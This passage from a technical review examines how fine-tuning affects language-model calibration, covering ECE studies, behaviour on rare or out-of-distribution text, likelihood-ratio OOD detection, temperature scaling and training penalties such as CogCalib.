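SFT doesn't always make models more confident. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, training them to answer with the number of the correct option. They tested the models on 100 similar questions in each of six other languages. The table gives average changes for three of the models. Entropy, which ranges from 0 to 2 bits, measures how evenly the probability is spread across the four options.

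| Model | Change in entropy (bits) | Change in probability of correct answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.34 | +0.29 | 45.3% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.19 | +0.05 | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +0.42 | −0.01 | 72.8% | 74.2% |

During fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-120B probably learned more about answering with a bare number than about language. Letting the original model reason before answering raised its accuracy by 41 points, more than fine-tuning did, without any training. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct spread out its probabilities without moving them toward the correct answers.

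Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning disturbing a model that was already calibrated, but they measured entropy and the probability of the correct answer, not ECE. Judging from their figures, the model seems to have been badly calibrated in at least one language. In Amharic, the average gap between its two most likely options fell by 0.43, so the gap was at least 0.43 before fine-tuning. With four options, that requires an average confidence of at least 0.57. The model's accuracy in Amharic was 37%, so it was overconfident by at least 20 percentage points. Spreading out the probabilities in Amharic probably improved its calibration. In French, where its accuracy was already 91%, entropy rose by only 0.11 bits.

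### Medical models

The effect of medical training on calibration is best measured by comparing one model's ECE before and after the training, but published studies often compare a medical model with an unrelated general one. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. LLaVA-1.5-med-7B, a medical model, had an average ECE of 44.3% and an AUROC of 49.5%, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Molmo-7B, a general model, had an ECE of 27.7%. The paper suggests that medical SFT may be the cause. But the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than medical training, so the comparison can't show that SFT made calibration worse.

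*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) suggests the opposite. When models judged whether medical statements were true, medical models generally looked better calibrated than general-purpose ones. However, the medical model MEDITRON-7B was still overconfident when its confidence was between 0.4 and 0.8. The study plots confidence against accuracy but doesn't calculate ECE.

Wang and colleagues provide the most controlled medical result. They rewrote MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, so that models had to write out the answer, and varied the share of known questions as before. ECE again rose with that share, so the effect probably doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions, but they still don't report the starting model's ECE. None of these three studies fine-tuned a model on law or finance.

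### Why the loss doesn't guarantee calibration

The theory that cross-entropy training produces calibration assumes that the training loss reflects the loss on new text. That is roughly true in pretraining and in the first pass of SFT, when most examples are new. If the model becomes too confident, it soon gets a new example wrong, and training on that example lowers its confidence.

From the second pass on, the model has already seen the answers. After 50 passes, Gekhman and colleagues' models answered every training question correctly. Complete certainty is then perfectly calibrated on the training set, so the training loss does not penalize it. If that certainty carries over to new questions, ECE equals the error rate. The two were close for Wang and colleagues' Llama 3 8B after ordinary SFT. On the small version of WinoGrande, its error rate was 22.0% and its ECE was 20.5%. On BoolQ,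 a set of yes-or-no questions, its error rate was 9.9% and its ECE was 9.5%.

The theory also holds only if the answers in the training examples are about as predictable as those in the test questions. Training only on questions that the model already answers correctly, as Wang and colleagues did, makes the answers too predictable. Khan and Misri made them less predictable by giving some of Laya's training examples random wrong answers. With 20% wrong answers, the model's average confidence on correctly labeled test examples was 12.3 points below its accuracy, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below.

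Those models were underconfident on the real task but close to calibrated for the data they were trained on. If the test set had contained the same shares of wrong answers as the training data, the models' answers would have matched roughly 68% and 50% of the test set's answers, and their average confidence was 71% and 54%. Part of this comes from the temperature adjustment, which also used the corrupted examples.

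The number of training passes and the share of familiar examples could easily have differed between the models in the earlier comparisons. This may help explain why the SFT version of Mistral 7B was fairly well calibrated while the SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident.

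## Do accuracy and confidence fail as text gets further from the training data?

A hospital's fine-tuned model may do badly on a rare disease that its pretraining text hardly mentions (domain distance), or on employment law if its fine-tuning data was all medical (test distance). In either case, the staff could cope with the lower accuracy if the model's confidence fell by the same amount.

### Common facts and likely answers

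Models answer questions more accurately about things that their pretraining text mentions often. *NanoKnow* (2026) measured this with nanochat, a small model whose pretraining text is public, by counting the documents that contain the answer to each question. Accuracy was more than twice as high when over 50 documents contained the answer as when only one to five did. When the question came with supporting text, accuracy still rose with the number of documents, but more slowly.

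Accuracy also depends on the name a question uses. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Pythia-12B, another model with public pretraining text, on questions about the same people and things under different names. Accuracy rose with how often the text mentions the person or thing by any name, and with how often it uses the particular name in the question. For questions that used the main name, the frequency of the person or thing mattered more.

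The pretraining text of commercial models is secret, so researchers use a topic's popularity as a substitute for its closeness to the training data. *I-CALM* (2026) sorted questions by the number of views of their subjects' Wikipedia pages, then compared the top third with the bottom third. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini both gave fewer false answers and had lower expected calibration error (ECE) on the top third.

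A model's accuracy can depend on how probable the correct answer is, even when the task requires no knowledge. In a shift cipher, the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

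McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated such tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It handled rare versions of tasks much better than earlier models had. It formed acronyms about as accurately from the second letters of words (99.9%) as from the first (100%), though it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. When the researchers made the tasks harder, the gap in accuracy between common and rare versions returned. For example, the model was much better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

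Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so the size of these gaps is out of date. As McCoy and colleagues suggest, a model that writes and runs a short program to decode the cipher should avoid the problem altogether.

### Confidence about rare things

For rare facts, confidence often falls much less than accuracy does. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend products and checked whether each one was in Amazon's catalog. For users seeking popular items, 52.1% of the Mistral model's recommendations were in the catalog, compared with 28.2% for users seeking obscure ones. Claude's figures were 50.0% and 40.0%. Average stated confidence hardly changed in either model, and expected calibration error (ECE) on the obscure items reached 0.588 for Mistral and 0.349 for Claude.

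*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports the same pattern for rare diseases. A model with 32 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on extremely rare ones. The AUROC of its average token probability fell from 0.79 to 0.36, which means that on the rarest diseases, wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. A hospital that discarded the answers with the lowest probability would have kept mostly wrong ones. The model's stated confidence still ranked its answers well on these diseases, with an AUROC of 0.905, so it held some usable information about the model's errors. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, stated confidence was close to useless on the same diseases (0.571 and 0.509). These figures are rough because the models diagnosed so few of the rarest diseases correctly.

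A model can also give a wrong answer a high probability and the right one almost none. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) collected wrong answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 0.95, and checked where the first token of the correct answer ranked. For Mistral 7B, the median rank was 6 on common facts and 42 on obscure ones. So when the model is confidently wrong about an obscure fact, its next few choices usually don't include the right answer.

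A familiar name can also keep a model's confidence up when its answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions whose options included both famous and obscure names. They were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure name and 3% of the time when they chose a famous one, but their average confidence was between 0.54 and 0.59 in both cases. Since 3% is far below chance, the famous names must have been mostly wrong options in this test, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary exams.

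### Is similar text easier?

These results concern particular facts and names. A broader hypothesis is that a model does better on any task whose text resembles its pretraining data. Yauney and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tasks. They used Pythia-6.9B, pretrained on the Pile, and two versions of T5, pretrained on C4. They measured similarity in six ways, using n-gram KL and versions of the embedding and perplexity measures described earlier.

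None of the 30 correlations between similarity and accuracy was significant after correction for multiple tests. Within a task, the questions a model answered correctly were also no closer to any pretraining document than those it got wrong.

This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. The reported p-values imply that there were about 16 tasks, and with so few, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.72 in magnitude to count as significant. The strongest correlation between KL and accuracy came close, at −0.67, for Flan-T5, the most accurate model, with no examples in the prompt. With two examples, it was −0.64. Flan-T5 therefore tended to do better on tasks more similar to the pretraining text. The other models may have been too weak to show any pattern. Yauney and colleagues also say that all the tasks may be so close to the pretraining text that the differences between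 them don't matter.

The researchers did find a clear effect when they changed only the language of a task. In one task, Pythia had to decide whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. Its accuracy was highest in English and fell steadily as they translated more of each post into another language.

A later experiment changed the pretraining text instead. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web pages that resembled the training examples of ten benchmarks and pretrained models on them. In a comparison of more than 500 models, this selection improved nine of the ten tasks and matched a strong existing selection method with less than half the compute. Models trained this way did worse on tasks outside the ten, which suggests that similarity to the particular tasks contributed to the gains and that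 better-written pages alone don't explain them.

The results are compatible because the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty as well as in distance from the pretraining text. More similar pretraining text helps with a given task, but similarity doesn't show which of two tasks is harder. For example, Yauney and colleagues gave the model the same kind of forum posts and asked whether each was written before or after noon. Its accuracy was no better than chance in any language, although the posts were about as similar to the pretraining text as before.

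### Harder questions at the same distance

Difficulty affects calibration too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty while leaving the text almost unchanged. They told 11 models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death. They also asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability for any guess.

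The models were underconfident on the easiest version of the question, the 20-year range, where their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. They were badly overconfident on the hardest, the 1-year range, where their confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. Psychologists have long known this "hard-easy effect" in people. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, so it changes too little when accuracy changes.

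The effect was much smaller in reasoning models. Michael and colleagues calculated how fast overconfidence rises as questions get harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence tracks difficulty, and a slope of about 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.73 for the other six models. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996.

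A study that finds worse calibration on "distant" questions may therefore be measuring the effect of difficulty rather than distance. For example, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of models trained to state their confidence, describes SimpleQA as the most extreme shift among its tests, but accuracy is also lowest on SimpleQA. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare near and distant questions that the model answers with equal accuracy.

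### Text unlike the fine-tuning data

Most early evidence on how models perform further from their training data comes from classifiers. Researchers built these by adding an output layer with a fixed set of labels to a pretrained model such as BERT, then fine-tuning it on labeled examples. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), Desai and Durrett found in 2020 that BERT and its successor RoBERTa were better calibrated than the image classifiers Guo and colleagues had tested, but still not well calibrated. Their calibration was worst on text from outside the fine-tuning domain.

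*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with a smaller network that had no pretraining, after training both to sort messages into 15 newsgroups. On new messages from the same groups, BERT was more accurate (87.4%, against 83.9%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher (9.5%, against 4.0%). The paper then tested both on messages from five other newsgroups. None of the 15 labels was correct for these messages, so a classifier should ideally have given each label a probability of 1/15, or about 7%, but BERT was often highly confident in one of them.

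*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) tested RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning to look for the cause. RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in hidden words, and on this task it was fairly well calibrated across seven kinds of text, with an ECE between 2.7% and 7.5%. Even with half the words hidden, the ECE never exceeded about 10%.

They then fine-tuned it to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. As training went on, its average confidence rose on new Quora questions, pairs of tweets and Wikipedia text unrelated to the task. Its confidence was always highest on the Wikipedia text, where it was close to 100% after three passes through the training data. Adjusting the temperature or stopping training earlier didn't solve this.

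He and colleagues attribute this to how fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations. Before fine-tuning, the representations of Quora questions, tweets and Wikipedia text were easy to tell apart. Afterward they overlapped much more, so the layer that produced the answer had less information about whether the input was unusual. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional data, and such plots can distort distances. The Wikipedia result is also hard to score, because text that doesn't pose the question has no right answer.

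Today's fine-tuned language models may be less prone to this. They keep their full vocabulary, so they can write "I don't know" or "none of these", and many developers train only small LoRA matrices. But the same mechanism could operate in them, and its effect on confidence should depend on how much fine-tuning changes their representations.

Within a single collection of text, accuracy doesn't always fall with distance from the fine-tuning data. When Yauney and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, its accuracy on new examples didn't correlate with their similarity to the fine-tuning data. However, the new examples came from the same sources as the fine-tuning data, so their distances from it varied little.

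### Predicting how much accuracy will fall

It would be useful to know how badly a model will do on new text before anyone has marked its answers. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways to estimate this for image classifiers. Some measured the distance between the old and new images using the classifier's internal representations. The paper's own method used only the change in average confidence.

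Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 88% on familiar images, and its average confidence falls to 73% on new images. Subtracting the 15-point drop in confidence from the original accuracy gives an estimated accuracy of 65% on the new images. This is a better estimate than 73%, the new average confidence, because it accounts for the 8 points by which the classifier was already overconfident. It works if the overconfidence stays about the same. The researchers could also use a regression to learn how many points accuracy usually changes for each point of change in confidence.

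They fitted such regressions on images with artificial faults, like blur, and tested them on new faults and on natural changes, like sketches in place of photographs. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy in percentage points. The last column is for ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

| Basis of the estimate | New artificial faults | Natural changes | ImageNet-A |
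|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original images | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence on the new images | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance between the image sets | 3.9 | over 9.2 | over 47.6 |
| Change in average confidence | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of the two sets of representations, worked as well as the change in confidence when the new faults resembled the old ones, but failed when the kind of change was different. We would expect this if changes of the same distance can do a lot of harm or very little, depending on what has changed.

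The change in confidence is a promising measure for language models only where confidence responds to accuracy. On the life-expectancy questions, confidence fell by 46 points from the easiest version to the hardest, while the real probability fell by 82. A regression could correct for that by multiplying the change in confidence by 1.8. But Mistral's product recommendations became 24 points less accurate while its confidence hardly moved, and multiplying a change that close to zero wouldn't correct the estimate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) makes the same criticism of all methods that use only the evaluated model's outputs, so it adds a second model.

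Developers who run a small, cheap model often train a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will get it wrong, so that a larger model can answer instead. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that such classifiers learn which kinds of question are easy in the training set, and that these patterns don't carry over to new datasets. It recommends signals from the answer, such as token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers, which need no training.

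Distance was also an incomplete guide to calibration error in models that match images with text. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) adjusted the temperature of 35 such models on one set of images and measured ECE on another. The Fréchet distance between the two sets correlated only weakly with the error, but it predicted the error better when combined with the similarity between the two sets of labels. This distance is measured from the images used to adjust the temperature, so the result doesn't show how distance from the training data affects an unadjusted model. For language models, the closest equivalent of a label set is the range of possible answers, which a distance between two sets of questions doesn't measure.

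### Comparing a model with its base

A fine-tuned model and its base model can be used together, as they are, to detect unfamiliar input. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the base model's probability for a text by the fine-tuned model's. The ratio is low for text that resembles the fine-tuning data, because the fine-tuned model predicts that text better than the base model does. If the ratio is high, the text is probably from elsewhere.

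The fine-tuned model's probability alone isn't enough, because a text can be improbable simply by being unpredictable. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical notes might be given three texts of 100 tokens each: ordinary medical prose, a mix of half medical prose and half random digits from patient numbers, and a letter about employment law. Each random digit adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to either model's loss. The losses below are invented totals for each text, in nats. The log of the ratio is the fine-tuned model's loss minus the base model's.

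| Text | Base model's loss | Fine-tuned model's loss | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prose | 240 | 180 | −60 |
| Medical note with patient numbers | 235 | 205 | −30 |
| Letter about employment law | 190 | 200 | +10 |

The note with patient numbers looks the most unfamiliar of the three by the fine-tuned model's loss. The legal letter ranks first by the ratio, because the note's digits add 115 nats to both losses and that amount cancels out in the ratio.

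This is the earlier split of the loss into entropy and KL divergence. Both models face the same entropy, so the average log ratio over any kind of text is

average log ratio = KL(text‖tuned) − KL(text‖base)

The average log ratio of base to fine-tuned probability is −KL(tuned‖base) on text written by the fine-tuned model and KL(base‖tuned) on text written by the base model. These averages differ by the sum of the two KL divergences, which is 0.153 + 0.116 = 0.269 nats per token in the earlier four-token example. The test works only if fine-tuning has changed the model, because otherwise the ratio would be 1 for every text. This fits a finding listed in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), that fine-tuning on the familiar data can make unfamiliar data easier to detect.

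The next table gives some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each number is the AUROC for telling familiar texts from unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | One model's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup messages | Whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
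| Requests of known types (CLINC150) | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 exaggerates the ratio's advantage. Newsgroup messages are long, and the probability of a text shrinks with every token, so the short film sentences seemed far more familiar than the messages. Averaging over tokens would probably have removed much of this error without a second model.

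The ratio did worse than a single model's probability on spam text messages. It relies on the base model to predict unfamiliar text reasonably well, but neither model predicts spam well because spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. When Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on examples of spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but this requires the developer to know in advance what the unfamiliar text will look like.

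Dividing by a second model's probability also helps detect AI-written text. Detectors that rely on one model's perplexity tend to flag formal human writing because it is predictable. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), adding a small model fine-tuned on human text removed this bias. The AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 on one set of human texts, but the detector worked less well across different AI models.

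Short questions are harder to judge than documents because they contain fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer first, then calculated the ratio in four ways. They tested Llama 2 models that other developers had fine-tuned on mathematics and law. The unfamiliar questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on general knowledge) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks).

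| Model and unfamiliar questions | Question only | Answer only | Question and answer | Answer, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Law, BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Law, PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Only the ratio for the answer stayed above 0.5 every time, which is why they recommend it. The last version beat it on both rows for mathematics but got the ranking for law almost exactly backward. The ratio for the question may fail because developers often compute the SFT loss only on answer tokens, so training doesn't make the questions themselves more probable.

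A specialized model's answer is informative because it often reveals the specialization. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model wrote that 30 of the 50 states have them, calculated that this is 60%, multiplied 60% by 50 and answered "30".

An older comparison using GPT-2 found that the ratio performed worse than a purpose-built detector, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models. Newer detectors use other methods. *AP-OOD* (2026), for summarization and translation, uses a model's representations of individual tokens, because familiar and unfamiliar texts can have the same average representation.

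The tests all tell us little about reliability because they measure whether the ratio detects text from another source, not whether the model makes errors on that text. The hospital's model might answer the legal question well using what it learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to choose between the fine-tuned model and its base, which makes sense if the base is better on unfamiliar questions.

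### When the text looks familiar

A model's probabilities can become wrong even when each text still resembles the training data. Suppose a model reads patients' notes and estimates the probability that they have a certain condition. When half the patients have it, as in the fine-tuning data, a prediction of 0.80 is right 80% of the time. The hospital then uses the model at a clinic where only 10% of patients have the condition. The notes of ill patients look the same as before, and so do those of healthy patients. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. Because the condition is rarer at the new clinic, the correct odds are nine times lower, at 0.44 to 1, which is a probability of 0.31. The model still predicts 0.80, and the likelihood ratio doesn't reveal the error because each note is as familiar as before.

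Changing the answer options can have a similar effect. Kadavath and colleagues found that including "none of the above" harmed the calibration of base models. When "none of the above" was correct, the models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most famous name 34% of the time.

Kim and Kang's experiment with the text before an answer showed that a prompt's format matters even when the answer stays the same. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a subtler change by adding an irrelevant variable to physics problems. In 12 of 35 groups of problems, this cut the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned to the correct answer to 61% of its earlier value or less, a drop of at least 0.5 nats in log-probability. Each group's score is the largest drop among several versions of the problem, so ordinary variation between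 wordings accounts for some of the drop.

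## What keeps or restores calibration after fine-tuning?

A developer can reduce a fine-tuned model's overconfidence by correcting its confidence scores afterward or by changing the training. Correcting the scores takes less compute because it doesn't require retraining the model. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out questions with known answers.

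### Temperature scaling

Suppose the hospital's model answers yes-or-no medical questions with a confidence of 0.95, but only 80% of its answers are right. The gap between its two logits is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A confidence of 0.80 requires a gap of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, so the best temperature is 2.94/1.39, or 2.12. Dividing the logits by this temperature lowers the average loss from 0.64 to 0.50 nats and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.15 to 0.

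Suppose the model is just as confident on yes-or-no questions about employment law but gets only 60% of them right. The medical temperature lowers its confidence on these to 0.80, which is still 20 points too high. Lowering it to 0.60 would take a temperature of 7.26. If the developer fits one temperature to an equal mixture of both subjects, every answer gets a confidence of 0.70, which is 10 points too low for medicine and 10 points too high for law. The ECE over the mixture is 0, so the developer would notice the problem only by checking each subject separately.

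Temperature scaling never changes which option is most likely, so always picking that option gives the same accuracy. It can change how questions rank by confidence, but only when they have more than two options. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and those of another 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01. Its confidence is higher on the first question, but at a temperature of 2 it is 0.39 on the first and 0.44 on the second. Such reordering can slightly raise or lower AUROC, but a single temperature adds no information about which of the model's answers are wrong.

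### When a correction carries over to new questions

A calibration correction can still work when the subject changes. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) study cases where the kinds of questions change but the right answer to each question doesn't. They prove that calibration carries over exactly when the average chance of being right stays the same at each level of confidence. The medical temperature failed on law because answers with the same confidence were right 80% of the time in one subject and 60% in the other. If the figure had been 80% in both, the temperature would have worked, however differently the questions were worded.

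Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training penalty for classifiers. The penalty requires questions from the new domain but not their answers, because a second output layer estimates how likely each answer is to be right. But that layer learns from the old domain's answers, so its estimates may also be wrong in the new domain.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well temperatures carry over between four sets of factual questions, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. ECE averaged 0.063 when the temperature was fitted and tested on the same set. Testing it on a different set raised ECE by an average of 0.089, to about 0.15, which is still much better than the average of 0.38 with no correction.

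The best temperature also depends on what the developer counts as the right answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested small BERT models on whether one sentence follows from another, using ambiguous examples each judged by 100 people. Matching the spread of human judgments required a temperature 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to single labels. The examples' unusual difficulty probably explains part of the difference, because the higher temperature also lowered ECE against the majority label in five of six cases. But a temperature fitted to single labels could also be too low for a hospital whose doctors often disagree, and the hospital would need several judgments per question to correct it.

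### Using the base model's confidence

A developer can use a base model to correct its fine-tuned version without marked answers if the base model is better calibrated. Tan and colleagues give the fine-tuned model's answer to the base model and use the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. Across three instruction-tuned models and five datasets, this lowered the average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16. Temperature scaling with marked answers from the same dataset lowered it to 0.09.

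Running a second model takes extra time and memory, so Tan and colleagues also trained a single linear map from the fine-tuned model's final internal representation to the base model's. This method uses only the output layer of the base model, and its average ECE was 0.19. They conclude that post-training doesn't erase the information needed for calibration, since such a simple map can recover much of it.

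Unlike the temperature, the linear map worked equally well on question sets it hadn't been trained on. But its average ECE on the four factual sets was about 0.20 for Llama, compared with roughly 0.15 for a temperature fitted on another set. A developer who has marked answers from a related subject may therefore do better with temperature scaling, even though its calibration worsens more when the question set changes.

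The base model can also be used to choose a temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, pick the temperature that brings the fine-tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on multiple-choice questions. They use only questions on which the two models choose the same option, because otherwise the base model's confidence is about a different answer. For example, suppose the fine-tuned model prefers B out of four options and the base model gives B a probability of 0.20. No temperature can lower the fine-tuned model's probability for B to 0.20, because the top option of four always has at least 0.25. The closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes all four options equally likely.

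Across the subjects of MMLU, this method lowered the average ECE of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling, fitted on only a small set of labeled answers for each subject, reached 9.7%. The base model can come from a different developer. With Gemma's base model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

The method needs no marked answers, so a developer can easily repeat it for each new subject. It still depends on the base model being calibrated on that subject, which is less likely if the subject is rare in the pretraining text.

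Scoring answers with the base model works badly for reasoning models. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tried it on five Qwen3 models. When the base model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.43 on all five datasets, so wrong responses tended to get higher scores than right ones. They suggest this happens because long chains of reasoning are too unlike what the base model would write, and because the trained model can solve problems the base model can't.

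### Using agreement between two answers

Zollo and colleagues correct a model's confidence using how often its sampled answers agree. They sample two answers to each unlabeled question and record whether the two match. A single comparison is weak evidence about one question, but the match rate over many similar questions is informative. If 200 answers have an average token probability near 0.90 and the second answer matches in 130 cases, the corrected confidence for such answers is 0.65. The correction is a step function that never falls as the original score rises. After fitting it, they need only one answer to each new question.

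The evaluation covered nine reasoning models on up to five datasets, for 36 model-dataset combinations, with 400 questions used to fit each correction. Average ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a version fitted to marked answers. The correction didn't improve the ranking of answers, but a small classifier trained to predict agreement from the model's internal representation raised AUROC from 0.655 to 0.685, with an ECE of 0.083. Sampling 100 answers to every new question gave an AUROC of 0.836 but required much more computation.

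The next table shows ECE when the questions used for fitting differed from the test questions. The language tests used the same kind of mathematics problems in different languages.

| What changed | Token probability, uncorrected | Token probability, corrected | Trained classifier, corrected | 100 samples per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
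| General question set | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

Correcting the token probabilities made them worse when the mathematics dataset changed, probably because the same token probability then corresponded to a different rate of agreement. The classifier was more reliable.

A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, which seems to matter more for facts than for mathematics. When the fitting and test questions came from the same dataset, confidence based on 100 samples had an ECE of 0.037 in mathematics and 0.144 on general questions.

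### Penalizing confidence on known examples

Several methods change the training instead. Mixing in pretraining text and training on a model's own answers both reduce forgetting, but the studies of them described earlier didn't measure calibration. Wang and colleagues, who found that known examples cause the most overconfidence, designed a method called CogCalib to deal with those examples directly. Its loss for each example is

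loss = cross-entropy + α × confidence penalty, if the cross-entropy is at most t

and ordinary cross-entropy otherwise. The threshold t separates examples the model already predicts well from those it has yet to learn, and α sets the strength of the penalty. As the model improves, more examples count as known. The program therefore regularly runs the model on a few hundred training examples and resets t to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. A short period of ordinary training comes first, so that an unfamiliar answer format doesn't make known facts look unknown.

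Wang and colleagues tried three penalties. One is label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the observed token from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other tokens. By the gradient rule, training then stops raising the token's probability at 0.9. Another penalty preserves entropy by subtracting a multiple of the distribution's entropy from the loss. With two options and a multiple of 0.5, the loss is

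−ln p − 0.5 × entropy

which is lowest at a probability of about 0.90, not 1. Both penalties put a limit on confidence, but they don't adapt that limit to how often the model will be right on new questions.

In Llama 3 8B, CogCalib reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary SFT. The table shows ECE, in percent, after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. The model was not fine-tuned on the other tests.

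| Test questions | Ordinary SFT | Temperature scaling | CogCalib, label smoothing | CogCalib, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 13.5 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 18.0 | 15.9 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Business | 18.4 | 16.1 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

CogCalib transferred better than the temperature did, and it kept accuracy about the same or raised it slightly. Applying the penalty to every example lowered accuracy because it also slowed the learning of unknown examples.

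Label smoothing gave better calibration on OpenBookQA, but the entropy penalty did better on tests that were harder and further from the training domain. A developer who checked only the training domain would have picked the worse method for business or psychology. The entropy penalty may have left the model underconfident on OpenBookQA, so that its confidence happened to match its accuracy on harder questions.

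The advantage over temperature scaling may be exaggerated. With 500 labeled questions from the same dataset, a single temperature should usually bring average confidence close to accuracy, but here it reduced ECE on OpenBookQA only from 11.2% to 9.9%. In Tan and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced Llama's ECE on TriviaQA from 17% to 2%.

Training objectives that preserve variety also slow the sharpening of the token distribution. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested one that combines focal loss with GEM, but they didn't measure calibration. A model can give varied answers and still be wrong more often than its probabilities imply.

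### Fine-tuning a preference-trained model again

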